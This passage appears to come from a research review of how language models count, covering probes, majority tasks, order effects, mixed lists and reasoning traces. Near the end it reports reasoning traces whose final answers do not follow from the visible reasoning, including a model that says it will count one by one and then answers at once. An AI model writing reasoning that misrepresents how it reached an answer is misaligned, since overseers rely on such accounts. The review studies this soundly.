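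Probing an untrained network would show how much of a probe's score comes from the architecture and the prompts. Before training, attention is usually close to even, so the last token receives roughly the share $n/(n+40)$ described in the earlier example. An untrained transformer would therefore probably get a high $R^2$ on Venkatesh's prompts. The useful measure is how much the trained model improves on the untrained one, both in $R^2$ and in the share of exact counts.

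The table shows four other checks, which bear most directly on whether the probe has found a count that the model uses.

| Study | Shuffled labels | Count varied apart from length | Test on counts left out of training | Edit of the probe's reading in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dai and Fan | For digit classifiers | Yes, in mixed lists | Yes | Yes, almost no effect at the last token |
| Ait Hou and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, no effect |
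| Garcia | Yes | Yes | No | No, changes the output scores instead |
| Venkatesh | No | No | Yes | No, removes an MLP's output instead |
| Acharya and colleagues | No | Yes, with matched word lengths | No, tests on new words | No |

Venkatesh's probes pass the test on unseen counts because each length has only one prompt, so leaving out a prompt also leaves out its count.

Dai and Fan come closest to providing all the evidence needed, but it comes from separate experiments. They separated count from length in mixed lists, but only fitted probes there. The shifts that changed the answer were in lists of identical letters, where a model that used length would have responded the same way. Making those shifts in a list of apples and bananas would be a direct test. If the number of apples the model reports changes with a shift along the count direction, but not with an equally large shift along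 the length direction, the model has a count of apples and uses it.

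## Whether choosing the majority class is the same problem as counting

A model could answer "Which animal appears more often?" by counting the cats, counting the dogs and comparing the totals. It could also identify the more frequent animal without computing either total.

Sensing dominance takes much less machinery. Suppose a head attends evenly to a list of $n$ animals and adds 1 for each cat and −1 for each dog. With $a$ cats and $b$ dogs, its output is

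$$\frac{a-b}{n}.$$

For "cat dog cat cat dog" this gives 0.2, which is positive, so the answer is cat. Dividing by $n$ loses the total but can't change the sign, so the network doesn't need a start token or any other way to recover the total.

When the counts are close, however, slightly uneven attention can change the answer. With 51 cats and 49 dogs, the output is 0.02, and with 501 and 499 it is only 0.002, although cats lead by two in both lists. If each dog gets 5% more weight than each cat, 49 dogs outweigh 51 cats. An extra 0.5% is enough for 499 dogs to outweigh 501 cats. A model that counted both animals exactly would be as accurate on these lists as on one with 90 cats and 10 dogs, as long as it could count that far.

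### What the theory covers

In formal language theory, the two-class problem is the majority language, the set of strings with more a's than b's, such as "aab" but not "abb". Sälzer and colleagues point out that a single linear inequality defines it. Their idealised networks have perfectly even attention and enough precision to represent fractions like 1/1,000, so the +1/−1 head above solves the problem in one layer.

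They also cite several theoretical and experimental results showing that transformers learn majority efficiently but not parity, which is whether a letter occurs an even number of times. One proposed explanation is that parity is more sensitive to small changes in the input. Changing one letter always changes the parity, but in a random string of 101 letters it changes the majority only about 8% of the time. An exact count also determines parity, so on long strings exact counting should be at least as hard to learn as parity, while majority can be much easier.

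Yehudai and colleagues prove limits for Most Frequent Element, their task of giving the largest count. Their first proof uses a list in which no animal repeats within either half. If the two halves share an animal, the highest count is 2, and otherwise it is 1. To tell these cases apart, a one-layer network has to pass enough information about the first half through its attention heads. With $h$ heads, dimension $d$ and $p$ bits of precision, this requires

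$$dhp \ge \Omega(\min\{m, n\}),$$

where $m$ is the vocabulary size, $n$ is the length of the list and $\Omega$ means "at least proportional to". The argument also covers naming the most frequent animal, since it is easy to check whether a named animal occurs in both halves. But with only cats and dogs, $m$ is 2, and almost any network meets the requirement.

Their result for deeper networks doesn't help with two classes either. It concerns how strongly the network must magnify small differences between its inputs, and it applies only when the vocabulary size is larger than the dimension. When the vocabulary size equals the dimension, they show that one layer is enough, with an MLP whose width grows with $m^2$. The difficulty in these proofs comes from having many classes to compare. Their experiments test only Query Count, not the task itself.

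Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) give a more pessimistic result in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*. Each input is a string of random bits, and the answer is the majority within a hidden subset that makes up a fixed fraction of them. The learner has to find out which bits belong to the subset. It sees only approximate gradients, which may hide the subset, because the learner gets the average gradient over all possible subsets whenever the true gradient differs too much from that average. Answers are coded as 1 and −1, and according to the theorem, the mean squared error stays close to 1, which is the error from always outputting 0.

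The theorem can't be right as stated. If the hidden subset is half of a long string, its majority matches the majority of the whole string about 75% of the time. A model that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to the overall majority therefore has an error of 0.75 without any training. The proof relies on a lemma that treats the hidden majority as almost unrelated to the overall one. Even a corrected theorem would have little bearing on the cats and dogs case, because the prompt already specifies which items matter.

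### Garcia's majority test

Garcia thinks a model has to count internally to find the majority, and expects the readout problem from the counting tests to appear in this task too. The test used 432 prompts that mention two kinds of animal in varying ratios and ask which appears more often. Garcia fitted probes on 296 of them to predict how many times the first animal occurs, and kept 136 for testing.

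Qwen3-8B named the right animal 51.4% of the time, which is about chance. The best probe, at layer 2, predicted the first animal's count with an $R^2$ of 0.9998, but its direction was nearly orthogonal to the output head's columns (cosine 0.003). When Garcia added a bonus based on the probe's output to the answer scores, accuracy rose to 100%, whether the bonus was 5, 10 or 50. With random directions in place of the probe's, accuracy averaged 49.4%.

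This is a single run on one model, and Garcia describes it as exploratory. As in the counting tests, the 100% score mostly measures what the probe can do. It does show that layer 2 contained enough information to identify the majority class, and that this information didn't reach the answer. But the run doesn't test whether the model itself compares two counts.

Garcia doesn't state whether every prompt had the same total number of animals, and the interpretation depends on it. Five cats beat three dogs but lose to eight, so the number of cats can't determine the winner if the number of dogs varies freely. Garcia says that the first animal's count does determine the winner, which suggests that the total was fixed. In that case,

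$$a - b = 2a - n,$$

where $n$ is a constant. Any linear probe that predicts the number of cats then predicts the margin equally well, with the same $R^2$. The same is true if the number of dogs was fixed instead. Under either design, the probe can't show whether the model represents a count or only a lead.

The model's own accuracy, 51.4%, is hard to explain under either account. A model that detects dominance or keeps rough counts should at least get lopsided lists right. Garcia doesn't break the accuracy down by ratio, so it is unclear whether the model fails on those lists too, or perhaps names the same animal nearly every time.

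### The order of the items matters

Counts and proportions don't depend on the order of the items, so a model that used either one accurately would give the same answer with the list in any order. Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Does Every Instance Count Equally?*, tested this with 15 models. Each prompt contained 2,000 short texts, 1,100 from one class and 900 from the other, and the model had to name the larger class.

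In each of five tasks, the model had to decide which of two categories was more common: positive or negative texts, people or places, odd or even answers to maths problems, texts with one "the" or texts with several, and "java" the place or Java the programming language. The researchers arranged the same texts in seven different orders. The table shows results for seven of the models. Accuracy and the gap between orders exclude prompts for which the model gave no usable answer.

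| Model | Accuracy over all orders (%) | Best order minus worst (points) | No usable answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 | 40 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 | 64 | 40 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 76 | 62 | 34 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72 | 47 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61 | 90 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58 | 70 | 0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 57 | 67 | 0 |

All 15 models had a gap of at least 40 points between their best and worst orders. Some of this is chance, because most orders had only 30 prompts per model, and picking the best and worst of seven orders could produce a gap of about 20 points even if order had no effect. But the effect was also consistent in direction, with models generally doing best when the majority class came first and over half doing worst when it was in the middle.

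Difficult texts are unlikely to explain the wrong answers. Chen and colleagues used only texts that two models had classified correctly one at a time. Even if a model misclassified 10% of the texts at random, it would still assign about 1,080 to the larger class, with a standard deviation of 13.4. A tie at 1,000 is six standard deviations below that, so the chance of naming the wrong class would be around one in a billion.

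Uneven weighting explains the pattern better. If early texts count for 23% more than late ones, 900 early texts outweigh 1,100 late ones. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much each text affected the final choice in three models. Early texts had the most influence in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which was right every time when the majority came first and almost never when it came in the middle or last. In two Gemma 4 models, influence rose most towards the end of the list, and both did better with the majority last than in the middle. The researchers treat these estimates as descriptive because they didn't test them by changing the activations.

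Models that reason before answering often seem to stop reading early. Chen and colleagues read 222 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer. In 72% of them, the model mostly went through the texts from the beginning and typically stopped within the first 200. A model that classified only those 200 texts, all correctly, would always be right if the majority class came first, never if it came last, and about 92% of the time if the order were random. In one trace, DeepSeek-V4-Flash labelled 500 texts, found that the classes alternated, checked the last hundred and answered that the classes were tied, missing the 200 extra texts of the majority class in the middle.

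A trace may omit something that affected the answer, but the order effect doesn't depend on the traces. Telling three of the models to use every text, or to count in batches, didn't reliably improve their accuracy. Giving Qwen3.6-35B-A3B five times as many output tokens nearly eliminated the unusable answers but left a gap of 50 points.

At this length, the models evidently neither count the texts accurately nor give them equal weight. This doesn't show which method they use on short lists, because 1,100 items is far more than any model in Dai and Fan's catalogue could count.

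### Majority questions in Oolong

*Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that includes questions about which label is most common. In its synthetic part, models answer these questions about collections of short texts with two to ten possible labels, along with questions about exact counts, patterns for particular users and changes over time. Most models scored below 50% at 128,000 tokens, but the overall scores combine all these questions, so they don't show how well models choose the most common label.

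When Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label next to each text, the scores of four models rose by only 0.8 to 10.9 points. With the labels supplied, a most-common-label question is much like the list of cats and dogs, except that the labels are scattered through a long text. Finding and combining the labels therefore seems to cause most of the difficulty, although these scores again cover all question types together.

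A model can score low because it leaves questions unanswered. At 256,000 tokens, GPT-5.2 attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% right. Gemini 3 Pro returned nothing for 45% of the questions because it used up its token limit while reasoning. All three are now old models.

Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, provide indirect evidence on whether such questions need a running tally. They trained Qwen3.5-4B separately on Oolong and 21 other tasks, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. In one version, tokens in each text could attend only to that text, and only the question and answer tokens could attend to the whole collection. This barely changed the Oolong score, which should have dropped if attention had to carry a tally from one text to the next. But three quarters of the model's layers use a recurrent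 mechanism instead of ordinary attention. The researchers left those layers unchanged, so those layers could still have carried a tally along the list.

### Varying the margin and the total separately

A direct test would use lists that repeat two words, such as animal names, in random order, ask for an immediate answer, and vary the margin between the two counts independently of the total. The table compares a model that can count each animal exactly up to 100 with one that detects only the difference in proportions.

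| Cats against dogs | Margin | Margin as share of list | Exact counts up to 100 | Sensing proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 : 4 | 2 | 0.2 | Right | Easy |
| 51 : 49 | 2 | 0.02 | Right | Hard |
| 60 : 40 | 20 | 0.2 | Right | As easy as 6 : 4 |
| 510 : 490 | 20 | 0.02 | Unreliable | As hard as 51 : 49 |

Chen and colleagues come closest to this design. They varied the number of texts from 100 to 2,000 and the split from 55:45 to 90:10, using one selection of texts. At a fixed split, a model that estimates proportions should do about as well on long lists as on short ones. Accuracy stayed fairly stable when the majority came first, but generally fell as lists got longer when the majority came in the middle or last. A test of margins would therefore need many random orders for each pair of numbers to average out position effects.

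Accuracy alone might still not be enough to tell whether a model is comparing approximate counts or sensing proportions. If the counts follow Weber's law, comparing 510 with 490 is exactly as hard as comparing 51 with 49, and sensing proportions predicts the same result.

Researchers could intervene on a model's activations to test whether it compares two counts or tracks only which class leads. Take one list with 30 cats and 31 dogs and another with 40 cats and 41 dogs. The right answer to both is dog. Suppose a researcher finds the part of the activations that encodes the number of cats and copies it from the longer list into the shorter one. A model that compares counts would then have 40 cats against 31 dogs and should answer cat. A model that tracks only the lead should still answer dog, because dogs lead by one in both lists. The test works only if the edit leaves the model's representation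 of the lead unchanged, so the researcher would have to find the cat count using lists in which the margin and the total vary independently. Garcia probably used a fixed total, which would not allow this.

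## Why mixed and complex entities are harder to count

A list that mixes cats and dogs also makes counting harder, even when the model doesn't have to say which animal is more common. A counting task can get more complex in four ways: the list has more items, it has more kinds of item, the model has to work out which items qualify, or the items are spread through complicated sentences. The table gives an example of each.

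| What changes | Prompt | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| More items | apple, apple, apple, apple, apple, apple, apple, apple, apple. How many apples? | 9 |
| More kinds of item | apple, fig, apple, plum, apple. How many apples? | 3 |
| Membership to infer | whale, trout, bat, eagle, dolphin. How many mammals? | 3 |
| Entities in a sentence | The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over. How many vehicles? | 3 |

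Nearly every model can count to 3 in "apple, apple, apple", so errors on the last three prompts would have little to do with the size of the number. The model might count the wrong items, lose the count, or reach the right count but fail to turn it into an answer.

### Different items, same total

Hasani and colleagues compared lists of one repeated fruit with lists in which every fruit was different. They used CountScope, which decodes an item's activations by moving them into a short prompt. At the ninth item, the probability of decoding the right number was 0.84 when the fruits were identical and 0.12 when they were all different. In the lists of different fruits, the probability was 1.00 at the third item, 0.57 at the fifth and 0.07 at the seventh.

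Qwen2.5 7B, the model in this test, still keeps track of the total, though. In the same lists, the last comma gives the answer 9 with a probability of 0.90, and the model gave the right total for every list of different fruits, compared with 92% of the lists of identical ones. A fruit's activations also have to encode which fruit it is, which may obscure the number or make it harder to transplant, whereas every comma is the same token.

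The model depends on the commas more when the fruits differ. Replacing the activations at every comma with those at the first comma lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 0.97 when the fruits differed and 0.75 when they were identical. When Hasani and colleagues removed the commas from the text, Qwen2.5 still counted at least 97% of the identical lists correctly, but only about 75% of the lists of different fruits.

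Llama 3 has the most trouble counting lists in which only some of the fruits repeat. It gets the total right for 94% of lists with one repeated fruit and at least 99% of lists with no repeats, but for only 1% to 6% of lists such as "apple, apple, orange". A model that counted kinds of fruit instead of individual fruits would fail on the partly repeated lists and succeed on those without repeats. But it would also answer 1 for a list of nine apples, and Llama 3 usually doesn't. Llama 3 may count kinds in some lists and individual fruits in others. Its wrong answers would help to show whether it does, but Hasani and colleagues report only the accuracies.

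### Counting only some of the items

When every fruit in the list is different, the answer to "How many apples are there?" is always 1. Qwen2.5 gets this right 89% of the time if the question comes first, but only 58% if it comes last. It always gives the correct total for these lists. Neither a limited capacity nor a blurred count can explain errors when the answer is 1, so the model probably struggles to pick out the apple. Llama 3 does better when the question comes last (100%) than when it comes first (78%), so knowing the target in advance doesn't always help.

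Selection gets harder when the items to be counted are not next to each other. For example, a list might contain two apples, then three oranges, then four more apples. Hasani and colleagues found that the last apple carries the number 4, not 6, because the count restarts after the oranges, though it continues if only one other fruit interrupts the apples. A model that answers with the largest number it finds in the list would therefore say 4. To get 6, it has to add the two groups or gather the apples in some other way.

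Venkatesh tested the smallest possible mixture, nine repetitions of "apple" with one "banana" as the fifth word, and asked how many times "apple" appears. All five models answered incorrectly when the words were separated by spaces.

| Model | Ten apples | Nine apples and a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | 8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 14 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 8 |

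Commas corrected the mixed list only for Llama-3.2-3B. Venkatesh concludes that the two larger Qwen models can count but fail to detect the banana. This fits the 3B model, which answers 10 in both cases. The 7B model's answer drops by two, so the banana does affect it, and the error must be of some other kind. (In a separate test that moved the banana along the list, Venkatesh reports that both models changed their answer only when it was near the end, which contradicts the 7B model's 8 in the main test.)

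In 10 of Qwen2.5-3B's 36 layers, the last token attends up to four times as strongly to the banana as to an average apple. Venkatesh takes this to mean that the model detects the banana but doesn't use the information. But the banana could attract attention just by being different, and a head that attends to it may be adding it to the count rather than leaving it out. All these results come from one prompt per condition.

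Dai and Fan ran a larger test on six open models, using lists that mixed a target item with other items. The models gave the exact number of targets only 10% to 48% of the time, even though that number was far below each model's capacity for counting identical items.

A probe trained on these lists usually came close to the right number without being exact. It was within one of the true count more often than the model's own answer in four of the six models, by 12 to 55 percentage points, but exactly right more often in only three, by 3 to 16 points. In those three, some information about the count seems to be lost between the activations and the answer. The other three models gave the exact count more often than the probe did, so the comparison gives no sign of such a loss.

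Dai and Fan also argue that long runs of identical tokens can't be what limits counting, because lists without such runs are even harder to count. Their result shows that runs aren't the only difficulty, but runs could still be the main one in lists of identical letters, since mixed lists also require the model to select which items to count.

Some models handle this extra work well. In another of Dai and Fan's tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash counted one digit in a row of mixed digits, such as the 2s in "2 2 7 5 5 5 2 7 7". Its limit was 326, close to its capacity of 352 for identical letters and within the range of its repeat scans. But Gemini reasons before it answers, while the six open models answered immediately, so we can't tell whether the reasoning or other differences between the models explain its result.

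GPT-5.4 did much worse. It can count 208 identical letters, but it failed two of the six tasks in this series at the smallest size Dai and Fan could construct. Across the models that failed this way, 73% of the answers for 20 or fewer items were within three of the right number, and Dai and Fan suggest the models misread the question. They haven't tested this, and being within three means little when the right number is four, since any answer from 1 to 7 qualifies.

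### Cities, chemicals and telephone numbers

The kind of item can affect a model's count even when the model has to count every item in a list. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) asked four models to count the items in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. Each list contained one kind of item, with no duplicates, separated by vertical bars. For each kind, they made 20 lists in each of four length ranges, from 7–17 items up to 550–650.

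The semantic gap is a model's accuracy on its best kind of item minus its accuracy on its worst. The gap is 41 percentage points for OpenAI's o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The headline claim of a gap of more than 40% is therefore true only of o3.

Comparing only the best and worst of six kinds also exaggerates the differences. If a model had a 25% chance of success on every list, chance alone would produce a gap of about 12 points between its best and worst kinds, with 80 lists per kind. The gaps for DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 may therefore be mostly noise, but o3's is far too large for that. The size of o3's gap may be partly because one of the length ranges, 85–115, includes its capacity of 103 identical letters in Dai and Fan's catalogue. Near that limit, a small increase in difficulty can turn mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones.

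Ríos-García and colleagues argue that token counts don't explain the gap. When they matched the lists by number of tokens instead of number of items, the gap grew in three models and hardly changed in o3. But a chemical name takes 41 tokens on average and a city about three, so a list of 1,000 tokens holds about 24 chemicals or more than 200 cities. The gap should therefore grow in this test whatever its original cause. The original lists support their argument better, because models sometimes struggled with symbols, which were the shortest items, but handled the longer phone numbers well.

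Finding where one item ends and the next begins doesn't seem to be the main problem either. All the models except o3 were better at copying a list with a tag around each item than at counting the items. Supplying the tags in the prompt left the gap almost unchanged for o3 and Claude but narrowed it from 14 points to 2.5 for DeepSeek-V3.

To test whether meaning matters, the researchers shuffled the tokens inside each item, which turns a city's name into nonsense but leaves the number of items the same. Accuracy changed substantially in the three models they could test, and they conclude that models depend on the meaning of what they count. But the prompt still asked for the number of cities, and a list of nonsense words arguably contains none. When the prompt also named the separator, which made clear what to count, shuffling did not make a large difference. This suggests that the drop came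 from uncertainty about which strings qualified, and that the difference between cities and chemicals depends more on their typical tokens than on their meaning.

Training can change these differences. The researchers compared a base model, Tulu 2 13B, with six versions trained further on pairs of preferred and rejected answers unrelated to counting. They conclude that the effect on each kind of item depends unpredictably on the dataset. But accuracy on addresses fell in all six, from 16% to between 9% and 12%, so at least that drop doesn't depend on the dataset. Accuracy on phone numbers rose from 20% to 30% in one version and to 23% in another trained on the same data by a different method, so much of the variation may be noise.

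### When membership depends on a rule or on earlier events

Every item in the lists of cities belongs to the category being counted. In a mixed list, the model must also decide which items belong, such as whether a bat is a mammal, and mistakes here can make the count wrong even if the model adds correctly. Oolong's majority questions also require the model to classify items, although supplying the labels improved scores by less than 11 points.

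Dai and Fan used rules instead of knowledge to determine which items count. One rule deletes every digit that stands alone, so the correct count of 2s in "2 2 7 5 5 5 2 7 7" is 2. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, this rule lowered the limit from 326 to 238. A rule that turns a second digit into the target, so the model must count both, lowered it to 253. When the digits formed blocks in a grid, the same two rules gave limits of 334 and 340. The grids had more digits per block, and Dai and Fan suggest that the model's limit depends on the number of separate blocks rather than the number of digits. These results come from single scans of one model, and repeat scans of its capacity for identical letters ranged from 290 to 394.

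Whether an item counts can depend on what happened before it. Suppose an account locks after three failed logins, and logging out resets the number of failures to zero. To determine whether the account is locked, a model has to count the failures since the last logout. Probes fitted to Qwen2.5-1.5B as it read about 4,000 simulated sessions of this kind identified which of six states the account was in 89% of the time. When the order of events mattered, the probes were right 81% of the time, while a method that ignored order could be right at most 60% of the time. The model was therefore tracking the order of events as well as which ones had occurred.

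But the probes could hardly distinguish two failures from three. When telling these two states apart required knowing the order of events, the probes were right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Stating the rule in the prompt raised this only to 56%. Yet the same model correctly counts up to eight repeated words in Venkatesh's test. The difference may be that in the sessions, other events separate the failures and the model isn't asked for a total.

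As uneventful steps accumulated, the probes more often misclassified accounts with two failures as locked. They were right 82% of the time just after the second failure, but only 10% after five to eight further steps. A lock is permanent, so accounts with a long uneventful stretch may be locked more often, and the probes could have learned that pattern from their training data rather than detected a change in the model's count. Two probes trained on separate halves of the data also agreed on only 34% of the cases that the original probe got wrong. They should have agreed much more often if the model had stored a definite but wrong count. The model probably had no clear count in these cases, although a linear probe could also miss a count stored in some other form.

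In Dai and Fan's tests, Gemma 4 26B showed a related weakness when tracking objects that swap places. When asked after three or four swaps for the location of an object that had just moved, it answered correctly 40% to 75% of the time, yet it could always repeat the last swap. In both tasks, individual events are easier to recover than their combined result.

### Entities in sentences and passages

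When entities appear in a sentence, a model has to handle grammar as well as count. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tested models on centre-embedded sentences, which place one clause inside another. Models answered six types of question about each sentence, including how many distinct entities it contains. "The dog that the mailman startled barked" has one inner clause and two entities, while the hardest sentences have six inner clauses and seven entities.

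Questions about the number of entities were the easiest type for the three models that answered without reasoning first. Making the sentences implausible, for example by having mailmen prescribe medicine, changed accuracy on these questions by only 5 points, compared with 28 points on questions about what someone did. So counting the entities seems much easier than working out how they are related.

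The model may not need the sentence's meaning to get the right answer. Each entity appears once and has its own "the", so counting that word is enough. A harder test would mention the same entity twice in different words, as in "The dog barked, and the animal ran away", where the answer is 1.

It is also unclear how much worse counting gets as clauses are added, because Madhusudan and colleagues' results by depth combine entity counts with questions about who did what. On plausible sentences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's combined accuracy without reasoning falls from 96% with one inner clause to 56% with six. A model that counted perfectly and got one in nine of the other questions right would also score 56%. With reasoning turned on, DeepSeek and Claude sometimes reached the right number of entities and then wrote that one of them might not count. In those cases, the models counted correctly but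 had trouble deciding which entities to include.

Qwen3-8B chose the correct digit from nine options on 13.7% of Garcia's passages about several kinds of animal, compared with 57.7% of plain lists. But probes recovered the correct count from its activations on 98.7% of the passages and 100% of the lists. Most of the extra difficulty therefore seems to arise after the model has encoded the count.

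To explain the difference, Garcia measured how much the final activations vary between prompts with the same answer. The measure is

$$\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{V_{\text{within}} + V_{\text{between}}},$$

where $V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance among prompts with the same count, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the averages for different counts. It is 84% for the passages and 56% for the lists. Garcia attributes the higher figure to the variety of animals, distractors and wordings, and argues that it makes it harder for a fixed set of output columns to pick out the right digit.

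Activations can encode the count precisely even when most of their variance is among examples with the same count. Suppose that activations have just two dimensions, one equal to the count plus a tiny error and the other depending on the topic. If the counts from 1 to 9 are equally common, their variance is 6.7. With a topic variance of 35, 84% of the total variance is among examples with the same count, but the first dimension alone always gives the right number.

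There are also signs that the count itself is somewhat imprecise. In the final layer of Qwen3-8B, a probe reaches an $R^2$ of 0.974. If counts from 1 to 9 are equally common, that means a typical error of about 0.4 items, so rounding would give the right number a little over three quarters of the time. At layer 2, a probe gives the right number on 96% of prompts. The passages may therefore make the count both less precise and harder to read out.

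### Locating the error

Mixed lists most clearly impair a model's choice of what to count. Qwen2.5's errors when the answer is always 1 are hard to explain any other way. The best evidence that the count itself is damaged comes from the login sessions, where not even a small number is readable. The best evidence for a failed readout comes from Garcia's passages and three of Dai and Fan's models. These results come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which problem is most common.

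The banana test could help to distinguish these errors if researchers also read the model's activations along the list. In "apple apple banana apple", a correct count of apples would go 1, 2, 2, 3. If the count in the activations rises at the banana, the model has counted the wrong item. If it stays at 2 there but fails to reach 3 at the last apple, the model has lost the count. If it reaches 3 and the model still answers 4, the error comes after the counting.

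Venkatesh fitted no probes to the mixed lists, and Dai and Fan probed theirs only at the end of the prompt. It is still unknown, then, whether Qwen2.5-3B's internal count goes up at the banana when it answers 10 for nine apples and a banana. Testing this would also require a version with the question last, because a model that hasn't yet read what to count can't be expected to skip the banana.

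## What changes when the model writes out its steps

Writing out the items first nearly eliminates the errors that language models make when counting short lists of different words. Ait Hou and colleagues gave three models lists of 10 to 15 words and told them to enumerate the items before giving the total. Qwen 2.5 32B and Gemma 2 27B were right 98% to 100% of the time. OLMo 2 32B was right on all the even-length lists and 97% of the odd-length lists. When Qwen had to answer immediately, it got only 5% of the 11-word lists right.

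Reasoning seems to do much less for lists of identical letters. Dai and Fan compared 77 models that can run with reasoning on or off. With reasoning on, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model produced 224 times as many tokens.

The two tests differ in that the word lists are much shorter, their items differ from one another, and the prompt forces the model to list every item, whereas a reasoning model doesn't have to. That last difference may matter a lot. A version of Qwen 32B trained to reason got only 45% of the common-word lists right, compared with 70% for the ordinary version. Ait Hou and colleagues did not try the enumeration prompt on the reasoning version.

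### Keeping one's place in the list

Suppose a model counts the words in "cat, fig, lamp, drum" by copying them out. After it writes "lamp", its attention can find "lamp" in the prompt and move on to "drum". In a list of 300 a's, nothing marks where the copy should continue after the 150th. The model can number the letters as it writes them, but it has to stop when the copy is as long as the original, and that requires the count it is trying to find. Dai and Fan propose that this is why reasoning doesn't help.

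Their other tests support this. In one, the model follows a chain of links between words, such as "cat points to lamp", to the end. Claude Sonnet 5 can count only 89 letters, but it follows chains of about 300 links. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra, which can count 115 letters, keeps a running total through at least 320 additions and subtractions. A running total is also a number, so the difficulty with identical letters can't be that a count is hard to write down.

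Reasoning also helps models track four objects that swap places. It increased the number of swaps they could follow in 12 of 13 models, by a median factor of 4.6 across all 13, while their counting capacity rose by a factor of only 1.07. Several of the tracking limits are uncertain because the scans ended early. With four locations, only six swaps are possible, so single lines often repeat in a long history, but a sequence of several lines rarely does and may be enough to identify a position in the history.

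Dai and Fan also tested whether written steps can correct a damaged internal state. They took object histories for which transplanting activations had made Gemma 4 26B give a wrong location, and repeated the transplant with reasoning turned on. In 38 of 39 complete replies, the model went through the swaps again using the text, which contained all the information it needed, and gave the right location.

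The best evidence on shorter lists of identical items is the follow-up in which Hasani and colleagues added "Let's count step by step" to the prompt. On lists of 11 to 20 repeated words, accuracy rose only from 38% to 45% in Qwen2.5 7B and fell from 80% to 29% in Llama 3 8B. So length alone doesn't explain why enumeration worked so well for Ait Hou and colleagues. But this prompt doesn't force the model to write out each item, and these models are smaller. A direct comparison would have the same model write out a list of 15 apples and a list of 15 different fruits.

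### How far copying can go

A model that counts by writing out a list can count only as many items as it can copy. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied up to 420 letters in Dai and Fan's test, so writing out the list would extend its counting capacity of 352 by at most about a fifth. It dropped whole blocks when copying longer lists, and a similar error in its reasoning could explain why some of its counts are exactly 100 too low.

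Sonnet 5 copied 448 letters, so if it could number each letter as it copied, it should be able to count far beyond 89. Numbering may be harder than copying because the numbers interrupt the run of letters, so the text the model has just written no longer matches the prompt. Or Sonnet 5 may not be numbering the letters at all. In a test that combined counting with a trivial second question, it used almost no reasoning tokens. Asked to count 55 letters, it once replied "Let me count them one by one" and then immediately gave the answer. Requiring it to write a numbered copy would show which explanation is right.

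### What reasoning models write

The median is zero, but the models differ widely. Among the six open models that Dai and Fan studied in detail, reasoning raised capacity by 64% in gpt-oss-20b and 113% in gpt-oss-120b, lowered it by 40% in Gemma 4 26B, and left two unchanged. The sixth, Llama 3.3 70B, has no reasoning mode. The two gpt-oss models had the noisiest internal counts of the six, so they had the most to gain from writing out their steps. DeepSeek V3.2 fits the same pattern, counting only 12 letters directly but at least 80 with reasoning.

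In its written reasoning, Gemma counts the letters, discards the total, counts again in groups and continues until it runs out of tokens. Sixteen of the 77 models ran out this way before they clearly lost count, so Dai and Fan gave them four times the token budget. The median change rose to only one letter. Ten of the sixteen results are still lower bounds, but eight of those ten already count as gains, so raising them would barely change the median.

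Dai and Fan then classified 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong answer, with help from a language model.

| What went wrong | Traces | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model named an answer before counting, or described counting without doing it | 104 | 15 |
| It counted its own copy or numbered list, which didn't match the prompt | 247 | 35 |
| It counted in groups or used a formula, but got one quantity wrong | 151 | 22 |
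| It never settled on an answer, or the answer didn't reach the reply | 195 | 28 |

The second group fits the idea that models lose their place. In 96 of those traces the model numbered past the end of the list, and in 125 it stopped at a round total. In the third group, some models correctly calculated the number of letters as the number of commas plus one, but guessed the number of commas.

In 434 of the 697 traces, the final answer doesn't follow from the visible reasoning. The same happens with some right answers. Of 80 correct traces on lists beyond the model's capacity, 30 contain no actual enumeration. One model stopped its tally at 93, then wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", which was correct. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so some of these traces may have contained a count that Dai and Fan couldn't see.

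### Find the next item, update, read the total

Shan and colleagues also ran their test of scattered records with reasoning on. Each record names a different city and its score, and the passages held 1 to 20 records in up to 20,000 tokens. Across 12 groups of models, reasoning raised accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points on average. Without reasoning, median accuracy in the shortest passages fell from 100% for three records to 30% for ten and zero for twenty.

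When the model writes out its steps, some attention heads focus on the next record, whereas direct answers rely on heads that attend to most of the records at once. In one Qwen3-8B example with ten records, about 90% of one head's attention to records went to the next one.

Disabling such heads disrupts the list. Shan and colleagues switched off 128 heads in Qwen3-8B and six in Gemma 4 E4B partway through the reasoning. The rate at which the model failed to name the next record rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma. Disabling random heads in the same layers raised it by only 10 and 7 points. The rate of wrong totals rose by 100 points in both models, but this is less specific evidence because disabling random heads also raised it by 37 and 57 points.

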